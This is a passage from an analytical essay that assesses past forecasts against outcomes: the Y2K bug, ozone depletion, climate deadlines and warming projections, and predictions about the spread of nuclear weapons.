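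The engineers' warning required only that programs calculate with two-digit years, and many did. For civilization to stop, the chips built into power stations, lifts and telephone exchanges also had to depend on the date, and their failures had to spread faster than people could deal with them.

Turley (1997) gave an early reason to doubt this, reporting that many designers of such "embedded" systems were unworried because the new year would not affect their devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters still expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips to fail. Tests later in 1999 pointed to 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). In a factory with 10,000 chips, the forecasts implied 200 to 300 failures, while the tests implied a one-in-ten chance of a single failure.

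Official forecasts became calmer as this evidence came in. In February 1999 the same Senate committee (1999) wrote that it could not predict the outcome because the data did not exist. CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* (1999) reported that by late 1999 President Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns".

### The race to finish

Other forecasters doubted that the repairs would be finished in time. In December 1997 a congressional subcommittee extrapolated from the rate of progress at 24 large federal agencies and projected that 14 would finish late, including the Defense Department in 2012 and the Energy Department in 2019. Ed Yourdon, a well-known software consultant, concluded in a newsletter now among Bemer's papers that the federal government would not finish, "no maybes, no ifs, ands, or buts".

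By November 1999 the government reported that it had repaired 99% of its most important systems (Dorobek, 1999, *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says*). The extrapolation had failed because agencies worked faster than they had in 1997. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating body set up under United Nations auspices, reported that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 but only a few cents later, thanks to automatic tools. In *Reflection on Y2K*, Young (2000), who managed Y2K repair projects, found the tools disappointing and credited staff who worked very long hours.

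Young cites estimates of $300 billion for the worldwide cost and $8.34 billion for the US government's. The Senate committee collected other worldwide estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion. Part of the money bought new equipment that companies would have needed within a few years anyway.

### What failed

Some computer systems did break. According to the Senate committee, a ground station for American intelligence satellites failed just after midnight Greenwich time. About $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. Shops that had not installed a free software update charged some credit card customers twice.

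The committee could not verify every report. Goodwin (2000), in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, wrote that safety systems failed at ten nuclear power stations worldwide, but the committee listed seven nuclear plants, all with minor faults outside their safety systems. Many other failures probably went unreported. The committee noted that 32 countries had officially declared no incidents, even though reliable news services had described some there.

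The worst known harm came from a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, which miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so gave about 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the fault until May 2000. By then some women at high risk had missed the chance of further tests.

### What the quiet night proves

The Australian economist John Quiggin had argued before the date that the bug might never cause problems. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) looked at countries and organisations that had done little about it. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems. Most of eastern Europe did even less. A British task force told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Nothing serious happened in those countries, or in the many schools and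 small firms that had not prepared.

Quiggin concluded that most of the money was wasted and that most organizations should have fixed faults as they appeared. In his view, only systems that could not stop, such as an aircraft's navigation computer, needed repair in advance.

Quiggin thought the evidence was already decisive by mid-1999. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, which would leave about twice as many for 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That is a fair best estimate, but an uncertain one. If the true average for 1999 had been three critical failures, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and five or six would have been expected in 2000. Many of the systems that would have failed early had also already been repaired.

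In defense of the repairs, The Conversation points out that software companies sent their patches all over the world, so people who did nothing still benefited. The Cooperation Center adds that late starters could learn from others which devices were safe and skip testing those. Quiggin answers that this does not fit the official story that every organization had to check its own devices one by one. He also asks why Australia, which spent about A$12 billion, should not have waited and copied others as Italy did.

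The first answer is strong for ordinary office software and electronic devices. It is weaker for programs that a bank or a ministry had written for itself, because no supplier could send a patch for them. Quiggin's question about waiting also has limited force, because someone had to go first. The Cooperation Center says the organizations that started early were those that depended most on computers and had the most to lose by waiting.

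Lower dependence on computers is another common explanation for the calm abroad. It is plausible for very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, if anything. The Cooperation Center argued that spending was roughly in line with dependence, but its own spending index, which already adjusts for the number of automated systems in each country, still ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Cheaper tools and hidden costs might explain some of that gap, but dependence on computers cannot explain all of it.

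The most effective reply is that Italy spent far more than critics claimed. They said in 2000 that its government had spent only £1.6 million, but Goodwin reports that this figure covered only the coordination office's running costs and left out billions spent by ministries and businesses. Quiggin's article does not use the figure, and Italy did start late, but it is not an example of a country that did nothing. Russia is a better example, because Goodwin agrees that it spent far less than Britain. Even there, organizations set clocks back or switched to manual work, which is close to the approach Quiggin recommended.

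The small firms are Quiggin's best evidence, because they operated in the same countries as the large companies that spent heavily. In surveys taken before the new year, more than 70% of American companies said they had already had a Y2K failure, and the public had noticed almost none of them. So the fault was common, and people could usually fix it quickly. But a shop can write receipts by hand for a day, so we can learn little from it about a bank with millions of accounts. The shop also relied on the bank, the power company and the telephone company to have done their own repairs.

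### Anderson's survey

All these comparisons came after the event, but Anderson published his survey of Cambridge University on 11 December 1999, when the result could still have proved him wrong. The university had more than a hundred departments and colleges, which treated patients, ran particle accelerators and fed students.

In July 1998 Anderson had put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5%, and the chance of no measurable economic damage at only 20%. He had bought a country house with a well and a wood stove, partly because of the bug. Then the university's departments listed their systems. Most were fine, and most of the faulty ones only needed their date reset. The university had to replace a few, including radiation counters, burglar alarms and electronic door locks. Each of these had a simple workaround. If an electronic lock failed, for example, a locksmith could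 fit a metal one in half an hour.

Anderson concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing about the Y2K bug, and that small businesses that ignored it were acting rationally.

Anderson's survey is better evidence than the lack of major failures on the night, because he looked at what the faults would have done. But he excluded systems for which manufacturers had already supplied patches, including all the affected major equipment, such as scanners. The survey therefore shows that the university's own efforts achieved little, but it doesn't show that the manufacturers' efforts were unnecessary. Anderson also still thought a large bank might fail.

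### Why averted disasters and false alarms look alike

Nothing happens if a repair works or if there was no danger in the first place, so a quiet night can prove little, as the earlier arithmetic for the leaking dam shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would have caused serious disruption.

| Where the night was quiet | Chance of visible trouble if the danger was real | Belief in the danger afterwards |
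|---|---|---|
| A country that repaired almost everything | 10% | 47% |
| A country that did nothing | 80% | 17% |
| A country that did little but received patches from abroad | 40% | 38% |

These percentages are invented, but they show why people argue so much about Italy. The more its computers benefited from repairs, the less its uneventful date change suggests that the danger was small.

Incentives made it harder to judge whether the repairs were needed. Quiggin points out that managers who skipped them risked lawsuits if anything broke, but were unlikely to be blamed for spending too much. A reader quoted in *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's* (Hall, 2000) noticed that either result would have justified the spending, since a quiet night meant it had worked and a disaster would have meant it was too little. It is similarly hard to tell whether non-proliferation treaties explain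 why so few countries have built nuclear weapons.

Engineers could have produced much better evidence by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of each system and recording what happened, as the staff at NORAD did. Many organizations ran such tests, but Anderson complained that they refused to share their findings. Most of the remaining evidence is testimony. For example, a Sainsbury's manager told Goodwin that the supermarket's tills would have stopped working. He was in a position to know, but he also had a reason to justify the large amount spent on repairs.

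Many older Unix systems keep time with a counter that will exceed its maximum value in January 2038. Companies could use this as another opportunity to show what a date fault does, by testing their systems and publishing the results before they fix them.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. High in the atmosphere, sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The chlorine survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Chemists warned of this in 1974, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which led to a ban.

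The worst ozone loss did not happen either, but researchers can calculate what would have happened because they have measured the reactions in laboratories and can check their models against decades of ozone readings. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated continued growth in CFC production of 3% a year. In their simulation, the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern summer at middle latitudes.

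The 3% growth rate is an assumption, because how many CFCs people would have produced without the treaty cannot be determined from chemistry. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and other countries might have followed. Slower growth would have delayed the damage, but the gases would have kept accumulating because they last for decades in the air. It is therefore much safer to conclude that harm was averted for the ozone layer than for Y2K, where each company had its own programs and usually repaired them without recording what they would have done without repair.

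### The verdicts

The engineers' warning about the fault counts as "averted". Tests and the remaining failures showed that programs did miscalculate dates, and the warning led people to rewrite those programs.

The forecast that civilization would stop was "mistaken". It depended on embedded chips that needed to know the year, and hardly any did.

A possibility between those two claims, a serious economic disruption with wages, pensions and deliveries held up for weeks, remains open. The Cooperation Center was sure that the repairs had prevented a crisis, but it admitted that the full extent of the threat "will never be known".

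The repair effort was worthwhile for large systems that handled money, welfare payments or medical results. The Sheffield case is a good argument against waiting for faults to appear in such systems, because a wrong answer may look just like a right one. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, accepts that critical systems needed repair, but he recalls being on the board of a government organization whose instructions included checking the microwave ovens. Nobody knows how much of the $300 billion went on such work. Australia's official review of its spending was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

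## Climate deadlines and warming projections

Greenhouse gases such as carbon dioxide trap heat that would otherwise escape to space, so adding more of them to the air warms the planet. Peak temperature rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, and the damage mostly grows with that total. Unlike Y2K, climate change has no built-in date, so anyone who wanted to date it had to choose an event or a temperature limit and estimate when the world would reach it.

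Some of the famous climate dates were predictions of when something would happen, such as the Arctic losing its summer ice. Others were deadlines for action, or misreadings of scientific reports, that people later treated as predictions of events. Scientists' published projections of how fast the world would warm have held up much better than those dates.

### The ice-free Arctic summer

Arctic sea ice reaches its smallest extent each September. Scientists call the ocean ice-free when less than one million square kilometres of ice is left, because thick ice along the Canadian and Greenland coasts will survive longest. The 2007 minimum set a record low. That year Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, suggested that the summer ice could be gone by 2013, as Hot Topic's *Once upon a time there was an ocean* recounts.

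Maslowski's best-known date came later, in *Future of Arctic Sea Ice* (2012). He and his colleagues estimated that the volume of autumn ice had fallen by about 1,120 cubic kilometres a year between 1996 and 2007, leaving less than 9,000 cubic kilometres. At that rate, they wrote, the Arctic would be nearly ice-free in summer by "2016 ± 3 years". They also gave trends for other periods, and applying those to the remaining ice gives very different dates.

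| Years used for the trend | Ice lost per year | Date when the ice runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 1,636 km³ | 2013 |
| 1996–2007 | 1,120 km³ | 2016 |
| 1979–2004 | 343 km³ | 2034 |

The standard deviation they gave for the 1996–2007 trend was twice the trend itself, which is hard to reconcile with a margin of three years. But they admitted that the estimate was highly uncertain and offered 2016 only as the earliest date worth considering.

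Peter Wadhams, an ocean physicist at Cambridge, was less careful. He wrote in an email, quoted in *Arguing over when the Arctic ocean will be ice-free* (Payne, 2012), that he had predicted a collapse of the sea ice in 2015–16 and that it was already happening. He later expected it in 2017 or 2018, according to Science Feedback. In 2013 a Guardian blog said the US Navy predicted an ice-free summer by 2016, and gave the impression that the date came from an advanced new model. Maslowski told Pidcock (2013), in *Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years' time?*, that the date came from extending the old trend and was not a Navy prediction.

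Other experts objected at the time. Axel Schweiger, whose group produced the ice volume estimates that Wadhams probably used, told Payne, "I don't extrapolate the growth rate of my teenage children." *When will the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?* (Overland and Wang, 2013) compared three methods. Extending the volume trend gave 2020 or earlier, assuming a few more sudden losses like those of 2007 and 2012 gave about 2030, and climate models gave 2040 or later. Maslowski had good reason to distrust the models, which were about 30 years behind the observed loss, but extending a straight line through eleven years of data was no more reliable.

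In 2026 Arctic sea ice shrank to a minimum of 4.60 million square kilometres, more than four times the ice-free threshold. The 20 lowest minimums in the satellite record all occurred in the last 20 years (NSIDC, *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest*, 2026). The typical minimum is now 34% below the average of the early 1980s, but there has been no significant trend since 2007 (Thoman, *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, 2026).

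### Why the ice loss slowed

England, Polvani and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, found that September ice shrank four to five times more slowly between 2005 and 2024 than between 1993 and 2012. Similar slowdowns occurred in nearly 20% of the thousands of climate simulations they searched, even though greenhouse gases kept rising. Over 85% of the models implied that human influence alone would have melted more ice than disappeared, so natural variation had probably offset part of the loss. Carbon Brief's *Why the recent slowdown in Arctic sea ice loss is only temporary* explains that a slow cycle in the Pacific, for example, can bring cooler water to the North American coast and into the Arctic.

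Natural variation had probably also sped up the loss before 2007, so Maslowski and Wadhams had mistaken a temporary speed-up for the long-term rate. England and colleagues are less sure whether the human-driven loss has slowed too, because only about half the models show a slowdown.

In the simulations with a similar slowdown in ice loss, the slowdown had almost an even chance of lasting another five years and a one-in-four chance of lasting ten. Faster loss usually followed. *Identifying Arctic states vulnerable to rapid ice loss* (2026) cites a study reporting that winter ice has already fallen to record lows, in 2025 and 2026.

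The newest prominent date is 2027. CU Boulder's *Countdown to an ice-free Arctic* (2024) reports that the Arctic's first ice-free day could come that early, based on simulations by Céline Heuzé and Alexandra Jahn. This date is again a lower bound, and it refers to a single day rather than a whole month. Jahn called ice loss that soon very unlikely in Scientific American's *The Arctic Could Be Functionally Ice-Free in Just a Few Years*, which puts the likely date within two decades. Plenty of ice throughout 2027 would therefore be almost no evidence against their work.

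The forecasts of an ice-free Arctic summer in the 2010s were "late". The mechanism is real, the driver is still rising, and a third of the summer ice has gone. But the forecasters were wrong about how fast the ice would melt, so postponing the date by a year or two, as Wadhams did, was not enough.

### The Himalayan glaciers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, wrote in 2007 that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Its source was a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which took the date from a 1999 New Scientist article based on an interview with the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. No published study supported the date. An older Russian estimate that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink drastically by 2350 may have added to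 the confusion.

In January 2010 the IPCC withdrew its claim that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, after glaciologists pointed out that ice hundreds of metres thick could not melt so fast. The glaciers are melting and the harm is real, but the IPCC's date was at least several generations too early. A 2019 regional assessment projected that about a third of the ice would be lost by 2100 even if warming stopped at 1.5°C.

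### Deadlines for action

To set an action deadline, a forecaster needs a limit on warming and an estimate of how much more carbon dioxide people can emit before crossing it. This amount is the carbon budget. If the budget is B and yearly emissions are E, the budget lasts B / E years at the current rate. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero instead, average emissions are half as high, so there is twice as long:

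years to reach zero = 2B / E

In 2018 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit about 580 billion more tons of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C above preindustrial levels. At 42 billion tons a year, that would last 14 years, or 28 years if emissions fell steadily to zero. The Global Carbon Project, an international research group, estimated that 170 billion tons were left at the start of 2026, enough for 4 years at a constant rate or 8 years of steady cuts. By then the target had gone from difficult to almost impossible to meet, though no disaster had marked the change.

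Four well-known deadlines for climate action came from Noel Brown, who ran the New York office of the UN Environment Programme; Rajendra Pachauri, then chairman of the IPCC; the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank that ran the "100 months" campaign; and a *Nature* essay by seven prominent climate figures.

| Deadline | Act by | What would happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, 1989 | 2000 | Warming would go beyond human control, and rising seas could wipe out entire nations |
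| Pachauri, 2007 | 2012 | It would be "too late" |
| "100 months", 2008 | End of 2016 | The world would no longer be likely to stay below 2°C |
| *Nature* essay, 2017 | 2020 | The temperature goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable" |

Brown gave 2000 as the deadline for reversing the warming trend and expected the flooding to come later, though critics often list his warning as a forecast that nations would be under water by 2000. The survival of low-lying islands on 1 January 2000 is therefore not evidence for or against his warning. By contrast, the ice that remained in September 2016 did prove Wadhams's date wrong, because he had said there would be none.

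At the start of 2026, the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 2°C equalled about 25 years of current emissions. The "100 months" deadline was therefore much too early, although governments may still miss the 2°C limit. Brown's warning remains unresolved because seas will keep rising for centuries. Pachauri's cannot be tested because he did not say what it would be too late for.

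The *Nature* essay's warning has proved the most accurate. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) quotes its condition that emissions must not rise or even stay level after 2020. Emissions dipped during the pandemic and then reached new records, and Scientific American reports that experts now think the world is almost certain to pass 1.5°C. The less strict Paris goal of staying well below 2°C remains possible but unlikely under current policies.

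### "Twelve years"

In October 2018 the IPCC published a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and the Guardian said in a headline that there were 12 years left to limit a climate change catastrophe. Within months, activists and politicians were repeating the 12-year figure. The American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change, though she later said she had not meant it literally.

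Two papers trace the 12-year figure to different IPCC findings. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the estimate that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, or 12 to 34 years after the report. *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* (Wagner and Samaras, 2019) traces it to the finding that emissions would have to fall by about half by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C. The year 2030 is therefore either the earliest likely date for reaching 1.5°C or a deadline for cutting emissions to meet that target. Neither finding is a forecast of catastrophe in 2030, so the absence of one that year would not show that the IPCC was wrong.

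The year 2030 now looks about right as an estimate of when the world would reach 1.5°C. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55°C above preindustrial levels, the first calendar year over the limit. The limit refers to an average over about two decades, so one year above it is not enough, and 2024 began with a natural warm spell in the Pacific. An international group led by the climate scientist Piers Forster estimated that human activity had caused 1.36°C of warming by 2024 and was adding about 0.27°C a decade. At that pace, human-caused warming would pass 1.5°C in about 2029.

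### Testing the old projections

Climate models can match past temperatures partly because researchers adjusted them to do so, so temperatures after publication are a fairer test. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with what happened from each one's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. It analyses the IPCC's 2007 projection separately because ten years was too short to judge it.

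The first comparison was of warming over time. A projection can do badly on this measure because the modellers misunderstood the climate or because they misjudged future emissions. Emissions depend on decisions that physicists cannot be expected to predict, such as how many power stations to build.

The second comparison separated the two errors by using forcing, the change in the Earth's balance of incoming and outgoing energy that greenhouse gases, pollution particles and other influences impose. Its unit is watts per square metre, and doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7. The researchers calculated

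warming per doubling = 3.7 × warming / change in forcing

for each projection and for the real world. Suppose a modeller expects forcing to rise by 2 watts and the world to warm by 1°C. If forcing rises by only 1 watt and the world warms by 0.5°C, the temperature forecast was twice too high, but the physics was exactly right, because both results work out at 1.85°C per doubling.

In the first comparison, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning the difference was within the margin of error. Four others predicted too much warming and three too little. In the second comparison, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

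The most famous projection in the test is by James Hansen, a NASA scientist who told the US Senate in 1988 that global warming had begun. Hansen and colleagues had modelled three emissions paths and called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. In the table, the observed changes between 1988 and 2017 are set at 100.

| | Growth in forcing | Warming | Warming per unit of forcing |
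|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scenario B | 127 | 154 | about 121 |

Scenario B projected 54% too much warming. At the observed pace, the warming it projected for 2017 would have taken until about 2033, so the forecast was "late". Roughly half the error came from forcing that was too high, mainly because methane and halocarbons, including the gases that the Montreal Protocol restricted, grew more slowly than Hansen expected.

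The model still produced about a fifth too much warming for each unit of forcing. Hausfather and colleagues counted this as consistent with observations because the forcing and temperature records are uncertain. A small part of the gap comes from comparing air temperatures in the models with observations that use sea surface temperatures over the oceans. In a comment on *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), an article by Hausfather's co-author Gavin Schmidt, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. wrote that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He was right about the temperatures and probably had a point about the physics too, since Hansen's model was more sensitive to carbon dioxide than most current estimates allow. But by 2017 observed warming lay between Scenario B and the low-emissions Scenario C, so Hansen's range included it.

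Correcting for forcing also exposed some forecasts that had been accurate by luck. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 out of 1 on temperature, but only 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing, because Mitchell had left out the time the oceans take to warm. He had also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors cancelled out in the temperature projection. The correction did not raise the average score of all 17 projections, which was 0.69 in both comparisons.

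The 17 projections are not independent tests, since three come from Hansen's 1988 paper and two from his 1981 paper. They also cover only global average temperature, which is easier to project than ice, rainfall or the harm to people. The early successes are still impressive, because scientists in 1970 thought the world had been cooling for decades, and extending that trend would not have predicted warming. Unlike the *Limits to Growth* comparisons, this test could have shown the models to be wrong, since a projection of no warming would have failed it.

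Projections of average temperature came true roughly on time, so they need no verdict for missed dates. Future warming depends largely on emissions. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 and that countries' pledges, if kept, would lead to 2.3 to 2.5°C. Ten years earlier its estimates were 3 to 3.5°C. Part of the harm scientists warned about may therefore be "averted", although cheap solar panels and batteries now reduce emissions even where governments care little about the climate.

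### A date for the Atlantic collapse

Warming might also push parts of the climate past tipping points, beyond which they change abruptly and in ways that are hard to reverse. The most prominent attempt to predict when this could happen concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, in which warm surface water flows north, cools, sinks and returns at depth. Fresh water from rain and melting ice makes the surface water lighter, so it could stop sinking. A collapse of the circulation would cool northwestern Europe by several degrees and shift the tropical rains.

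In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen, a physicist and a statistician at the University of Copenhagen, estimated that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse around 2057, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. A system close to tipping recovers more slowly from small disturbances, as a ball rolls back more slowly in a shallow bowl than in a deep one, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. The Ditlevsens found both signs in sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870. They assumed a simple equation for how such a system approaches its tipping point and used it to calculate when the circulation would tip.

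Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 that the uncertainties were too large to give any date. The equation might not describe the real ocean, and temperatures in one region are only an indirect measure of the circulation. Ships also took few measurements in the nineteenth century, so apparent changes in the fluctuations may partly reflect changes in the records. When they applied the method to other data sets and regions, the date ranged from 2050 to 8065. The Ditlevsens' range accounts for statistical error but assumes that the equation and the data are right, so it is much too narrow. Maslowski's three-year margin had the same weakness.

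Later studies have not produced a firm date either. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues tested 34 climate models under extreme warming and found that the circulation weakened but did not collapse completely this century, because winds in the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined the models that ran beyond 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation eventually shut down in 70% of the simulations with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. The circulation may be too stable in the models, which is one reason the Ditlevsens turned to observations. The warning of a collapse is "open", and the danger deserves attention even though nobody can date it.

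### Whether deadlines backfire

Asayama and colleagues argue that climate deadlines are self-defeating. Politicians under pressure to meet a deadline may look for ways to extend it. They can redefine the target to let temperatures pass 1.5°C and fall later, or reflect sunlight away from the Earth to hold temperatures down while emissions continue. A countdown can also crowd out other aims, such as fairness, and give governments an excuse to use emergency powers. If the deadline passes without a disaster, people may stop believing climate scientists. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer and co-author, has since argued more broadly that treating climate change as a race against the clock distracts governments from poverty and other problems.

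They were right about the first danger. As the 1.5°C limit has become unattainable, officials have increasingly talked about exceeding it temporarily and then bringing temperatures back down, which depends on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air.

There is less evidence that missed deadlines reduce trust. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970 and found in 2021 that 48 had expired. They warned that such failures damage credibility, but they did not measure how the public reacted. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people used forecasts of icy roads to decide whether to spread salt. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of ice made people more likely to follow the advice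 and improved their decisions. Road salting is very different from climate policy, but the result suggests that stating the odds does more for trust than trying to avoid every false alarm.

Wagner and Samaras, a climate economist and an engineer, accept that the 12-year deadline was "much too precise", but defend it as a guide to action because ten or twelve years is close enough to focus attention and long enough to rebuild much infrastructure. A car sold in 2020 may still be on the road in 2040, and some American coal plants from the 1950s were still running in 2019, so decisions about what to build have to come long before the emissions cuts they make possible.

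This is a good argument for deadlines on particular decisions, such as when to stop building coal plants, but not for the idea that failure becomes total on a certain day. If warming passes 1.5°C, holding it to 1.7°C will still result in less harm than letting it reach 2°C, and a deadline stated without this fact gives people a reason to give up once it passes.

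## Forecasts of nuclear proliferation and nuclear war

Since 1945, forecasters have warned mainly that many more countries would build nuclear weapons and that somebody would use them again. Neither warning has come true on the scale most forecasters expected. The two should be judged separately, because researchers can study why each country did or did not build a bomb, but they have only one history in which to look for a nuclear war.

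### Kennedy's fear of 15 to 25 nuclear powers

By 1963 four countries had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. On 21 March a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963, *The President's News Conference*) answered that "unless we are successful" there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then said that "15 or 20 or 25" countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

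Three years later the defence writer Leonard Beaton suggested there could be 32 nuclear powers by 1995, unless arms control changed the trend. The table's count of actual nuclear powers includes Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb.

| Year | Forecast | Actual nuclear powers |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10 (Kennedy) | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 (Kennedy) | 7 |
| 1995 | 32 (Beaton) | 8 |
| 2026 | | 9 |

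Kennedy's remark is often misquoted. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a history of such forecasts, says he predicted 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, but Kennedy said only that there might be 15 to 25 in total.

His figures drew on a secret memorandum that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had sent him a month earlier, according to *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004). McNamara thought eight more countries might have the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built it, though India and South Africa took longer than ten years.

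In his memorandum, McNamara also rated how much each country wanted the bomb. Canada could have tested one within a year or two, but he rated its motivation "very low". Of the countries that had not yet tested a bomb, he rated only China's motivation "high". Kennedy left out these ratings, so the public mistook a list of countries that could build the bomb for a forecast that they would.

Yusuf makes a similar mistake about the intelligence agencies' joint estimate of June 1963, which he describes as repeating McNamara's forecast. According to the archive summary of *National Intelligence Estimate NIE 4-63* (1963), the agencies found that eight more countries had the means to build a nuclear force, but concluded that "there will not be a widespread proliferation" in the next ten years. This correct forecast came only three months after Kennedy's press conference.

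American intelligence was less accurate about individual countries. Five days before the first Soviet test, in August 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. In 1957 the agencies expected China to need more than ten years, but it took seven. Both governments had made the bomb a priority. The agencies then expected India to test in 1967 or 1968, but its government was undecided about the bomb and did not test until 1974.

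### Whether able countries build the bomb

Most forecasters assumed that a country able to build the bomb would do so. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country with the ability had yet resisted the temptation to build one. Canada already had. Beaton and the science writer John Maddox estimated in 1962 that it had been able to build a bomb since 1957.

The warning assumed that as more countries became able to build a bomb, more would do so. The number of able countries rose much as forecasters expected, helped by the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which spread reactors and nuclear training abroad from the 1950s. Many more countries could build a bomb today than in 1963, yet few have, which is strong evidence that ability does not lead to weapons in the way Healey thought.

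Forecasters also expected each country's bomb to prompt another country to build one. This happened in one chain, from the United States to the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan. In 1977 the analysts Lewis Dunn and William Overholt suggested that the chain could continue through Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Egypt, Syria and Libya, and perhaps reach Brazil and Argentina. None of those countries has built a bomb, nor have South Korea or Japan since North Korea's first test in 2006.

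Yusuf calculates that if every country ever treated as a leading suspect had built the bomb, there would be at least 19 nuclear powers. Most suspects never started a weapons programme. There are four main explanations for this restraint, and how we should judge the warning depends on how much each contributed.

A weaker version of the treaty Kennedy wanted was signed in August 1963. It still allowed underground tests, and American intelligence officials doubted that the extra cost of testing underground would deter anyone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 went further. Its members, except the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons, promise not to build them and accept inspections of their nuclear plants. Almost every country has joined, including South Africa, which first dismantled the six bombs it had built.

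But countries that had already decided against the bomb gave up little by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Yusuf reports that American intelligence removed all the developed countries from its list of leading suspects in 1966, two years before the treaty opened for signature. Inspections also had gaps. India, which never joined, made its 1974 explosive in supposedly peaceful facilities, and Iraq and North Korea ran secret weapons programmes while members.

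Alliances better explain why several of the richest countries expected to build a bomb did not. In a history of nuclear alarmism for the Cato Institute, the historian Francis Gavin writes that he found in the archives that America's strategy for defending Europe in the 1960s was largely meant to reassure West Germany so that it would not want its own bomb. In the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan to stop their nuclear weapons programmes. South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection, gave way, but Pakistan did not. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, and Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, emphasises how willing Washington and Moscow were to cooperate against proliferation despite their enmity.

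Part of this effort responded directly to the warnings. Until 1964 most American officials thought they could do little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and some proposed giving them to India and Japan. After China's first test that October, President Lyndon Johnson appointed a Committee on Nuclear Proliferation under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary. The committee reported that a major American effort had "promise of success in halting or retarding the spread". Johnson made stopping the spread a priority, and the 1968 treaty followed.

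The third explanation is that most countries did not much want the bomb. In a 1985 memorandum that Lavoy quotes, the US National Intelligence Council reported that incentives in the developing world "have not been as strong as once thought". A bomb is expensive, may lead rivals to build their own, and adds little to the security of a country that nobody threatens to invade.

The effects of weak demand and alliances are hard to separate, though, because a country under American protection has less need for a bomb. McNamara rated Japan's motivation "very low" but added that it depended on China. Forecasts can also underestimate demand. In 1962 Beaton and Maddox wrote that India, Sweden, Israel and Canada could build the bomb but had chosen not to, and they expected this restraint to last, but India and Israel have since built it.

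Luck cannot explain why dozens of countries never tried to build nuclear weapons, but it did matter in a few cases. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 before his secret programme had produced a weapon, and his defeat let inspectors find and dismantle the programme. Taiwan's last attempt ended in 1988, after one of its nuclear scientists defected to the United States.

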